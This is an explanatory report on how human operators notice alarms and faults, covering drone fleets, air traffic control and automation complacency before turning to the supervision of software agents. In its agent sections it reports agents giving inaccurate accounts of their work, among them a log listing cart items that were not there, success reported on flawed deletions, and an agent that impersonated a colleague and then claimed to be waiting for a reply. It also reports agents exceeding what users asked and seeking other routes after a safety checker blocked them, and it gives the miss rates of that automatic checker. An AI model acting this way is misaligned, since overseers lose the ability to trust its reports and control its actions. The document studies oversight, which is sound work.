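Once an alarm is overdue, the display should change the action it recommends. If a drone is already on the ground, for example, choosing a landing site no longer helps, and the operator needs its last known location and someone to send there. The overdue alarm should also have a colour or screen position that no other alarm uses, and its timer should keep counting up.

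That marking works only if overdue alarms are rare. The company should count them every shift, along with handovers and automatic landings, and review each one. If the same alarm is often overdue and nothing bad happens, its deadline is wrong or it shouldn't be an alarm.

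## Why operators miss alarms that are on the screen

An operator can miss drone 4's battery warning even if it stays visible for the full sixty seconds. Such misses have four common causes, each with a different sign.

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| Not looking there | The operator's eyes never reached drone 4 before the deadline |
| Looking without noticing the change | The operator looked at drone 4 but did nothing, and can't say afterwards what changed |
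| Tiring over a long watch | Misses become more common as the shift goes on, although the alarms stay much the same |
| Trusting automation to catch the fault | The operator answers alarms promptly but misses faults that were visible in the readings and raised no alarm |

The causes can combine. An operator who trusts the battery software may look at drone 4 less often, and an investigator using only an eye tracker would identify only the first cause. To find out whether trust is involved, the investigator can compare how often the operator checks batteries with the software on and off.

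Distraction is a common reason operators don't look. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, summarise an earlier analysis of incidents that air traffic controllers reported voluntarily. The percentages they give imply 17 cases in which a controller failed to monitor available information. Nine involved distraction by another task, three high workload, two poor vigilance and three something else. The reports may understate vigilance problems, because controllers are less likely to notice that their attention drifted than that they were busy.

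### How people divide their looks

A widely used model explains where people look by four factors:

- Salience is how strongly something stands out, as a flashing light does.
- Effort is the work of moving the eyes, head or mouse to reach it.
- Expectancy is how often the person expects to find something new there.
- Value is how much the information matters.

The SEEV model is named after salience, effort, expectancy and value. Effort makes an operator less likely to look at something, and the other three factors make a look more likely. If drone 9 is on a second monitor and hasn't needed help all day, the operator will seldom look at it, even though losing it would be as serious as losing any other drone.

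Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) built the four factors into a NASA computer simulation of a human operator. *N-SEEV* (Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues, 2009) extended the model to predict how many eye movements a person makes before looking at a new signal. In preliminary tests, its predictions were close to pilots' scanning and noticing times. A designer could use such a model to compare layouts before recruiting operators, but would still have to test the chosen layout, because scanning a cockpit differs from scanning a fleet.

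Scanning can't replace an alarm that attracts attention, because the operator may see the warning too late. Suppose an operator checks twelve drones in a fixed order, spending 10 seconds on each and reading the battery level first, and so returns to each drone every 120 seconds. If a warning is equally likely to start at any moment and nothing draws attention to it, the operator first sees it between 0 and 120 seconds later, and sees half of all warnings after the 60-second deadline. If choosing a landing site takes 15 seconds, the operator has to see the warning within 45 seconds, and sees 62.5% of warnings too late.

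Changing the order of the looks may not help. The table assumes the same 10 seconds per look.

| How the operator scans | Warnings first seen after 60 seconds |
|---|---|
| All twelve drones in a fixed order | 50% |
| Next drone chosen at random each time | 59% |
| Four drones twice as often as the rest, when those four produce 90% of warnings | 29% |
| The same pattern, when those four produce only 10% of warnings | 59% |

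The operator has six looks a minute for twelve drones, so each extra look at one drone leaves one fewer for the rest. Favouring some drones helps only if the operator has correctly guessed which will need attention.

An alert removes most of this delay, because people can find a drone quickly once they know which one to look for. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025), five professional military helicopter pilots had to look at a named drone among those they were controlling in a simulator. They took a median of 0.48 seconds with two drones and 0.67 seconds with seven.

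In Shillig and colleagues' study, pilots sometimes looked at the wrong drone first, often the one they had used most recently. An alert that marks the drone itself should reduce this confusion more than a name in a message window. The data don't establish the study's conclusion that pilots lost track of locations once they had more than two drones, since no difference between fleet sizes was statistically significant and the median with four drones was only 0.54 seconds.

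### What twenty controllers failed to recall

Endsley and Rodgers studied how air traffic controllers divide their attention when someone else is directing the traffic. Twenty working controllers from the Atlanta en route centre watched replays of real operational errors, in which a controller had let aircraft get closer than the rules allow. Each watched three replays of the ten minutes before an error, and the analysis covered 14 errors. The researchers stopped each replay two minutes before the error and again when it occurred. They blanked the screen, gave the controllers an empty map of the area, and asked them to mark and describe every aircraft.

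The controllers marked an average of 8 aircraft out of about 13. For the aircraft they marked, they gave the number in the call sign correctly 38% of the time and the speed 28% of the time. They knew whether an aircraft was turning in only 35% of cases. They identified only 23% of the aircraft that were still carrying out an instruction, so they often could not have told whether a pilot had complied.

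Controllers' recall declined quickly once there were more than about eight to ten aircraft, but the number of aircraft had no significant effect on how well they identified pairs that were too close or soon would be. They apparently gave up details to protect the most valuable information, as the SEEV model would predict.

The controllers identified 86% of these pairs overall. But at the stop two minutes before an error, they named the two aircraft involved in only about 6 of 56 viewings, judging from the published percentages. Most of the correct identifications must therefore have been of errors that were already happening.

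Poor recall doesn't prove that a controller failed to notice something. In *Aircraft Importance and Its Relevance to Situation Awareness*, Gronlund, Ohrt and colleagues (1998) had 11 fully qualified controllers, then working as instructors, control simulated traffic, and paused the simulation to question them. The controllers remembered the positions of important and unimportant aircraft about equally well, but recalled flight data, especially altitude, better for aircraft that might come into conflict. Gronlund and colleagues suggest that controllers use position to decide which aircraft matter, then remember more about those. A controller may also remember only that one aircraft is above another, which can be enough to keep them apart.

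Endsley and Rodgers suspect that watching passively reduced awareness, and they compare their results with an earlier study of trainees who controlled simulated traffic. Adding the instructors' results makes the comparison less clear.

| Information recalled correctly | Working controllers watching replays | Trainees controlling traffic | Instructors controlling traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position | 67% | 86% | 80% |
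| Altitude | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Speed | 28% | 53% | 21% |

Both groups that controlled traffic did better than the passive viewers on position, but the instructors did no better on altitude or speed. The instructors' test was harder in one respect, because they had to give exact values, while Endsley and Rodgers accepted altitudes within 300 feet and speeds within 10 knots. The traffic also differed between studies. Passive monitoring may well reduce awareness, but measuring the effect would require an experiment that gives the same people the same traffic in both roles.

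### Looking without noticing

Change blindness is a failure to notice a change in a scene, often because the change happens during a brief interruption to vision or while the person is looking elsewhere. Suppose drone 4's battery symbol turns amber while the operator is looking at drone 7. When the operator looks back, no movement draws attention to the symbol, so the operator has to remember that it was green to notice the change.

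Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) attribute many aircraft accidents partly to pilots not noticing an unexpected, inconspicuous event outside the centre of their vision. They checked the N-SEEV model against 25 studies that reported how often pilots missed unexpected events.

The controllers' replays also show that people can be aware of the right objects and still miss the problem. In 8 of the 14 replays, at least one controller failed to identify the error when it occurred. In three of these, the controllers had marked both aircraft on the map but didn't report that they were too close. In the other five, they had left at least one of the two off the map. A brighter symbol might have helped controllers who left an aircraft off, but those who had marked both needed a display that showed how the aircraft related to each other.

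A drone fleet's display should keep a change visible after it happens. Drone 4's panel could show "62% → 18%" until the operator acknowledges the drop, so the operator doesn't have to remember the earlier value. An investigator can test for change blindness by hiding the display and asking which drones have changed in the last minute. The test should include drones the operator has looked at since the change, or it will mostly measure where the operator looked.

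### Tiring over a long watch

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe (2025) argues that attention declines rapidly over time in aviation, healthcare and other fields, regardless of expertise or motivation. He therefore recommends designing systems around this limit instead of trying to overcome it through training. Because the paper is a commentary arguing for that position, it supports planning breaks better than it supports any particular length of watch.

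Tiredness is also easy to confuse with the effect of rare events. Rich, Lowe and colleagues (2024) note in *Sustaining attention under monitoring conditions* that people can be slow to answer rare events and more likely to miss them. A drone operator might miss more alarms at three in the morning because of tiredness, or because alarms are rarer at night. Separating the two causes requires test alarms at the same frequency throughout the shift.

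Even then, a lower hit rate may only mean that the operator has become more reluctant to respond, like operator B in the signal detection example. So a test of long watches should record false alarms and response times as well as hits.

Limiting an operator's workload won't prevent every miss. Endsley and Rodgers cite several studies in which controllers made more operational errors under low and moderate workload than under high workload. These studies don't show that the error rate is higher in quiet periods, because they counted errors without establishing how much time controllers spent at each workload level.

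### Trusting automation to catch the fault

Automation that watches for faults can raise false alarms or miss real faults. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) tested how well people notice each kind of failure. Ninety-six participants monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, under low and high workload.

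Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, probably because a false alarm gives people something to check, while a miss leaves the screen looking normal. They also noticed fewer failures of either kind under high workload.

Participants looked about equally often at the three displays, and their detection of failures changed little with reliability. If all three displays had the same number of events, the least reliable one produced 60% of the failures but received only about a third of the looks. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people trust the whole system by default instead of judging each display separately. An operator may similarly fail to watch one unreliable drone more closely than the other eleven. The operator's screen could mark a drone whose sensors have recently been wrong, though this experiment didn't test that.

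More reliable automation doesn't solve the problem. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people monitored three video feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. 34% of participants caught the miss (95% interval about 24% to 46%), and 67% caught the false alarm. If two people watched independently, each with a 34% chance of catching the miss, both would overlook it about 44% of the time.

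Participants who missed the failures came to trust the system more, while those who noticed them came to trust it less. Missing a failure can therefore make an operator more confident in the automation. Telling operators about the faults they missed would correct this, provided someone checks the recordings for faults that neither the operator nor the software caught.

### Complacency or a reasonable use of attention

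Researchers often call poor monitoring of reliable automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for people's attention. People then have to neglect something, and the automated task may be the sensible choice.

The dispute is about whether operators look less often than they should. A rough calculation shows how often that might be. Let *a* be the time one check takes, *M* the average time between silent faults on a drone, and *k* the cost of each second that a fault goes unseen, measured in seconds of the operator's time. With a check every *T* seconds, checking costs *a*/*T* per second, and late discovery costs an average of *kT*/(2*M*). The total is lowest when:

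- *T* = √(2*aM*/*k*)

Suppose a check takes 2 seconds and *k* is 100. If a silent fault occurs every 10 hours, the best interval between checks is about 38 seconds. If the automation improves and a fault occurs only every 1,000 hours, the best interval is about 380 seconds. An operator who checks every 380 seconds would notice only 16% of faults within 60 seconds, so failing to notice one that quickly would not be evidence of carelessness.

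*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* finds instead, in its model of a flight simulation, that the best way to divide attention does not depend on the automation's reliability. The two results must rest on different assumptions about what is lost by looking and by missing a fault. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with consistently reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but improved over time. The researchers argue that complacency would not produce that improvement.

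Neither calculation rules out complacency, but both show that a missed fault is not enough to prove it. An investigator also needs a record of where the operator looked and a standard, set before the event, for how often they should have looked. The employer should choose that standard, since the employer decides how much losing a drone matters compared with other work. If the standard requires more looks than an operator has time for, the employer needs a better alarm or fewer drones per operator.

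### Cues triggered by where the operator looks

Software with an eye tracker can detect when an operator hasn't looked at a warning and add a stronger cue. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested this with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each commanded a simulated mission in which three drones searched for missiles that threatened a convoy. The display added a message, a colour change or a blinking box only when a participant hadn't looked at an important change within three seconds.

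Every participant completed one session with the cues and one without. Overall, scores were significantly higher with the cues (*p* = 0.013), but the gain appeared only among participants who did the session without cues first. Those who started with the cues did about equally well in both sessions (*p* = 0.770).

Practice is a likely explanation for the difference between the groups. Participants who had the cues second scored higher the second time because of both practice and the cues. For those who had the cues first, practice raised the later score without cues, which hid any benefit from the cues. If practice helped both groups equally, the cues produced about half of the gain among participants who had them second. But the groups may have learned differently, so Jei and colleagues recommend a further experiment in which each person works only with the cues or only without them.

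The experiment doesn't show that the cues prevent missed alarms. The score combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the number of late strikes, but did not count unanswered warnings. The cues were compared with a display without them, so an ordinary alert that always appears might have worked just as well. 88% of participants said they hadn't noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues consider this a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, but operators need to notice a sixty-second battery warning.

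Gaze triggers have a more basic weakness, because an operator can look at a warning without noticing it, as some of the 747 pilots may have done with VNAV ALT. If drone 4's cue depended on gaze, an operator who looked at the battery symbol without noticing the change would not get the cue. It would be safer to show the normal alert every time and use gaze only to decide when to strengthen it. The display must also work without eye tracking, because Jei and colleagues had to discard two participants' sessions with the cues when the eye tracker couldn't be calibrated.

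Cues can also be wrong. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) studied how imperfect automated cues in an augmented-reality headset affect visual search. As the title suggests, a cue that usually helps can still be too persuasive when it is wrong. A strong cue on drone 5 could draw the operator away from the real problem on drone 4.

### Returning after an interruption

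After working on one drone, an operator has to find out what happened to the others. Some people return too late because of cognitive lock-up, in which they stay with the first failure and neglect later ones. EHS Today describes a study by Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center in which 85 students monitored simulated airliner displays through a series of failures. Lock-up was related to differences in their working memory and ability to sustain attention. The countdown already recommended for alarms with deadlines may help, since it shows how long the operator can stay with the first failure before it is too late to respond to another.

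Jei and colleagues also interrupted their participants twice in each session and timed the first decision after they returned. The cues made no significant difference to that time. For complex decisions, the median was 7 seconds with cues and 11 without. For simple decisions, it was 5 seconds with cues and 4 without. The cues pointed out single events as they happened, and someone who has been away probably needs a summary instead.

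*Change detection support for supervisory controllers* (2018) examined software that alerts people to changes while they supervise ships holding their position automatically. The software showed potential value, especially when the operator's situation awareness was low. But it increased workload when operators had not been interrupted, which suggests that it should appear only when needed.

A drone display could therefore show a short list when the operator returns to the fleet view, with the nearest deadline first, such as "Drone 4: battery low, 35 seconds left." The list should include only urgent changes and disappear once the operator has dealt with them. The display should also keep the half-drawn route for drone 7, marked "not sent", so the operator doesn't have to remember where they stopped. This design still needs a test that measures both missed deadlines and the time to the first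 decision.

### Shorter watches and active tasks

If operators miss more alarms as a watch goes on, the obvious remedy is to rotate them. None of the experiments above compared rotation schedules, so a company should measure its operators' response times through a shift and relieve each operator before performance falls. The right time between rotations may be shorter at night or on quiet shifts.

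Each handover adds its own risk. Endsley and Rodgers cite an analysis of errors at US en route centres, which found that 3% involved poor briefings between the outgoing and incoming controllers. That figure doesn't measure the risk of a single handover. Even at 10 seconds per drone, handing over twelve drones takes two minutes, twice as long as drone 4's deadline. The outgoing operator should not start the briefing while an urgent alarm is open, and should remain responsible for alarms until the briefing ends.

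Active tasks keep the operator involved between alarms. The operator might choose the next survey area or approve each drone's landing site in advance. The evidence for this is indirect. For example, people who controlled traffic recalled aircraft positions better than the working controllers who only watched. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, also found that people with better manual skill at detecting aircraft conflicts responded faster and more accurately when automation failed in a simulated air traffic task. Much of the variation between people remained unexplained. The study also measured existing skill, so it doesn't show that regular manual practice would improve responses.

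Active tasks also take time. If the operator spends 15 seconds on each of twelve drones every ten minutes, the tasks take up 30% of the shift. An operator already busy 55% of the time would then be busy 85%, well above the 70% limit used earlier for choosing the number of drones. Foroughi and colleagues found that high workload makes people worse at noticing automation failures, so the software should offer these tasks in quiet periods and withdraw them when alarms start.

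## Reviewing and approving the work of software agents

Suppose a company asks a software agent to remove duplicate customers from its mailing list. The agent works for forty minutes, deletes 312 entries and reports that no duplicates remain. But nine of those entries belong to people who only share a name with another customer. Every deletion runs without an error, so the supervisor sees no warning. To catch the problem, the supervisor has to stop the deletions before they run or notice afterwards that the nine customers are missing.

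### What the supervisor sees

Most agents show the supervisor a trace, a summary and permission requests. The trace is a running text record of the agent's steps, often with reasons and screenshots. The summary is a shorter account, usually written by the agent. A permission request pauses the agent until the supervisor allows or refuses an action, such as running a command.

The table shows whether each of these works as an alarm or as a confirmation step. It also includes failed tests, which many programming agents display.

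| What appears | Does it work as an alarm? | Does it work as a confirmation step? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | No, because a faulty step looks much like the others | Only if someone reads it live and can stop the agent in time |
| Summary | No, because it omits any fault the agent didn't detect | No, because the work is already done |
| Permission request | No, because it depends on the type of action, not on whether anything is wrong | Yes, if the supervisor can tell what the action will do |
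| Failed test or error message | Yes, though usually without a deadline | No |

Many permission requests don't show what the action will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. In the mailing-list example, a supervisor can approve "Run dedupe.py?" without knowing that the script will delete 312 customers.

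### Checking finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft studies of people checking an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log recorded three items added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart had only two.

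The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can carry out a step badly even when the series of steps is sensible.

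For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each entry to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes per answer. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

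| Result | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | None of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface didn't help participants catch more errors, as they accepted 11 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came from no longer rejecting right answers. Participants identified errors about 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but this is uncertain because there were so few of them (standardised effect −0.65, 95% interval −1.54 to 0.12). They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer with it, which could make a supervisor less likely to check again.

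The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers added them by hand, following the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a tick.

### How developers check their agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they supervise agents. Each interview lasted about an hour and took place in July or August 2025. The developers set limits before a task, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Some instead noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

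Reviewing all of an agent's code takes a long time, and developers often have to start again after each correction because the agent may have changed something else. Developers in one study used four shortcuts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who checked an AI system's grading of student tests found it ineffective and frustrating to check every test.

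| Shortcut | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan instead of its work | The agent may not follow the plan |
| Accept code that passes its tests | The tests may not cover the fault, especially if the agent wrote them |
| Skim the changes and the agent's explanation | A small error is easy to miss, and the explanation may be wrong |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | The developer may not recognise an error |

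One developer shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. But the agents could agree because both made the same mistake, such as treating customers with the same name as duplicates.

The interviews show which checks developers say they use, but they don't measure how many errors get through. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether 36 people noticed errors while doing programming tasks with an agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident. Some made only general checks that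 could not have revealed the defect, while others saw evidence of it but misread it.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is a decline in the attention people give to permission requests after answering many of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, include it in a broader argument that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. The argument has four steps:

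1. Agents produce more text and actions than a person can follow.
2. The person who wants the work finished also has to approve its steps, and pays less attention as the requests continue.
3. People who leave the work to agents get less practice at it, so they become worse at recognising errors.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train agents, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

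The second step has the most direct evidence. Evidence for the third comes largely from studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from people's accounts of their own experience. The fourth is a possible feedback loop that nobody has yet measured.

The paper also argues that better tools would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because people would still need attention and skill to use them. The Microsoft results fit this argument, since a more informative interface didn't reduce the number of errors people accepted. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, the paper's response is that people can judge a search result before acting on it, while an agent takes actions itself and its supervisor has to follow a long plan as it unfolds. The distinction is reasonable, but only a study lasting months could show whether people adapt.

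Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

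Other studies suggest that people try to avoid these prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, a user's decision to let the agent act without asking contributed to the problem.

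Anthropic also describes a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused (95% interval about 12% to 16%). The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

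This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. The decline during a session is less certain. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

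Anthropic used the experiment to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic checker. The checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, or 5%, compared with 14% of all the commands. A person who approves every action is therefore a weak backup to the checker, at least for this kind of command.

### Habit or justified trust

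If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people approve out of habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns against interpreting repeated approval as growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. A company therefore needs to know how often its reviewers stop dangerous actions. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 5% of dangerous commands late in a session, while Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all prompts. The two groups are different, but the similar figures suggest that by late in a session, what a command would do had little effect on whether testers refused it.

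Habit is harder to separate from trust in field data. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agent-written code changes by 400 people over about seven months. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code.

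Yu and colleagues think habit is the more likely explanation, partly because the reviewers who began approving more also commented less. But reviewers have less to comment on when code is good, so comments could fall even if they read just as carefully. The agents received updates during the period and the study didn't measure code quality, so better code could explain some or all of the rise.

It can also be reasonable to approve a request without reading it. Suppose reading a request takes 10 seconds, one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a careful reader catches half of the dangerous ones. On average, the reader must read 20,000 requests to prevent one harmful action, which takes about 56 hours. Reading every request is then worthwhile only if a harmful action does more damage than losing 56 hours of work. A mistake in a throwaway prototype usually does less, while deleting a company's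 live database could easily do more.

Someone whose trust in an agent is justified should check its work more carefully when the stakes are higher or the agent is less reliable. Some evidence suggests that people do this. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person said they wouldn't use an agent's output directly for high-priority work. But another said that when busy, they might not notice they had stopped checking. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found an error.

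A company can test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did. Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing reviewers with planted errors and suggest responding to missed ones with a break, a change of duties or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge employees. As with test alarms, the planted requests should be rare, and the company should count how often reviewers refuse legitimate requests.

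### Which findings transfer to agents

The table shows which findings about alarms, confirmation and overtrust researchers have measured with software agents and which are still analogies.

| Finding from earlier sections | Evidence from software agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People notice few of the faults that automation doesn't signal | People often missed silent defects but readily caught visible failures | Measured with 36 people |
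| People confirm routine prompts out of habit | Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands | Measured by one developer, though the cause is less certain |
| Reliable automation leads to less checking | Reviewers approved more agent-written code and commented less | Change measured, cause unknown |
| Fewer false alarms usually mean more missed faults | Anthropic's automatic checker shows the same trade-off | Measured for software |
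| Frequent false alarms can make people slower or less willing to respond | Users complain of too many permission requests, but most requests aren't alarms | Analogy |
| Re-entering an identity prevents some wrong selections, as in the hospital trials | None of the agent studies above tested it | Analogy |
| A fixed limit on a reliable sensor can trigger an alarm | Works for quantities such as spending, but often not for whether the work is right | Transfers only in part |

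Anthropic's checker has two stages. The first stage alone wrongly blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage added, the checker wrongly blocks 0.4% but misses 17%. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, adding the second stage would raise the share of blocks that are correct from about 1% to 17%. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases, and its 95% interval is about 8% to 30%.

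When the checker blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. If the checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. These requests are more like drone alarms than ordinary permission requests are, because they appear only after repeated signs of trouble. Similar limits could cover an agent's spending, running time or number of deletions.

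Limits like these won't catch the error in the mailing list. A drone's battery alarm compares the measured charge with the charge needed to get home, and engineers can test the sensor against a known charge. But a count of 312 deletions isn't enough to identify the nine wrong ones, because a list could contain 312 real duplicates. The agent made its mistake in deciding what counted as a duplicate. Permission rules don't prevent this kind of mistake either. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents sometimes did more than users had asked without breaking any permission rule.

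The agent's report may repeat the error in its work. If the agent treats everyone with the same name as one customer, it will find no duplicates in the finished list and will report success. If it checks again the same way, it will miss the error again. A better check uses evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account, such as the contents of the pizza cart instead of the log. Anthropic's checker partly does this by examining the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations.

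An agent can also select the wrong object. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the company's computing jobs, chose the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. An approval prompt showing only that name might not have helped, because the user had never given a name. A better prompt would also show the job's owner and start time, so the user could see if it belonged to someone else.

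For the mailing list, the prompt could read "Delete 312 of 8,400 customers. Last backup: 2 a.m.", using figures from the database rather than from the agent. The supervisor would then see the scale of the deletion and whether the company could reverse it. If the next backup overwrites the old one, the supervisor has only until then to find any error, even though no alarm has sounded.

The supervisor could also check a random sample of the proposed deletions against the customers' addresses. With nine wrong entries among 312, a sample of 30 has about a 60% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 80 has about a 93% chance. The check works only if the supervisor can recognise a wrong entry. The company could require the larger sample when deletions are permanent and the smaller one when it can easily restore the list.

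## Running many software agents at once

A supervisor checking one agent's deletions may have other agents running in other windows. Participants in the first Microsoft study had three web tasks running at once. Anthropic lists directing other agents or automated pipelines as one of nine kinds of work people do in Claude Code sessions.

Some projects use more agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine agents worked in parallel on one AI safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings through a common forum. They closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 total hours, or about 89 hours each if they split the work evenly. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week.

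The largest published count of agents running at once comes from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes three measurements, one of which covers how well people and software oversee agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. The count doesn't show how many people were supervising the agents or how many agents had been started by other agents, so it isn't a fan-out.

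### Instructions sent to the wrong agent

Suppose a supervisor is running four agents, two of them on the same online shop. One is testing a new checkout page on a copy of the shop's data, and the other is repairing the live page. The first agent asks whether it can delete some old orders. The supervisor switches windows to look something up, then types "Yes, delete them" into the second agent's window.

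This is wrong-object selection, but agents give the supervisor fewer ways to tell units apart than drones or reactor trains do.

| | Reactor train | Drone | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it exists | Decades | Many flights | Minutes to days |
| Name | On the equipment | Belongs to the aircraft | May come from a folder or a task that several agents share |
| Appearance | Much like its twin | Same icon as the others | A window of text like the others |
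| Place | Fixed | Moves, but shown on a map | Wherever its window happens to be |
| Response to a command meant for another unit | Carries it out | Carries it out, or rejects it as invalid | May look for a way to make sense of it |

A plant operator has years to learn which valve belongs to which process train. But a supervisor of software agents may see an agent for twenty minutes, close it, and start another that has the same name but none of the earlier instructions.

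The last row may matter most, because "yes", "continue" and "try again" are valid instructions for almost any agent. If the second agent in the example has no pending question about orders, it may search the live shop for old orders to delete, much as the agent told to "cancel my job" picked the job with the closest name.

Agents themselves also choose the wrong recipients. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, which would have looked sensible to a supervisor glancing at its window.

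Neither that case nor the available counts of agents' errors show how often people send instructions to the wrong agent. Anthropic's monitoring figures count agents' actions, and the runs that Wang and colleagues studied came mostly from sets of test questions, with nobody switching between sessions. A rate from another field gives only a rough idea of the scale. At the adjusted rate from the New York emergency departments, about 124 errors per 100,000 orders, a supervisor who sends 150 instructions a day would send one to the wrong agent about every five days.

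A company could measure how often its people instruct the wrong agent by running the hospitals' retract-and-reorder search on its instruction logs. The search should look for similarly worded instructions sent to two different agents, and count a pair only if the person interrupted or withdrew the first one, because people sometimes give two agents the same task on purpose.

### The same command in two sessions

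A supervisor can pick the right agent and still be wrong about what it will do. Three settings act as modes:

- The permission level determines which actions need approval.
- The environment is the system that the agent's actions affect, such as a test copy or the live service.
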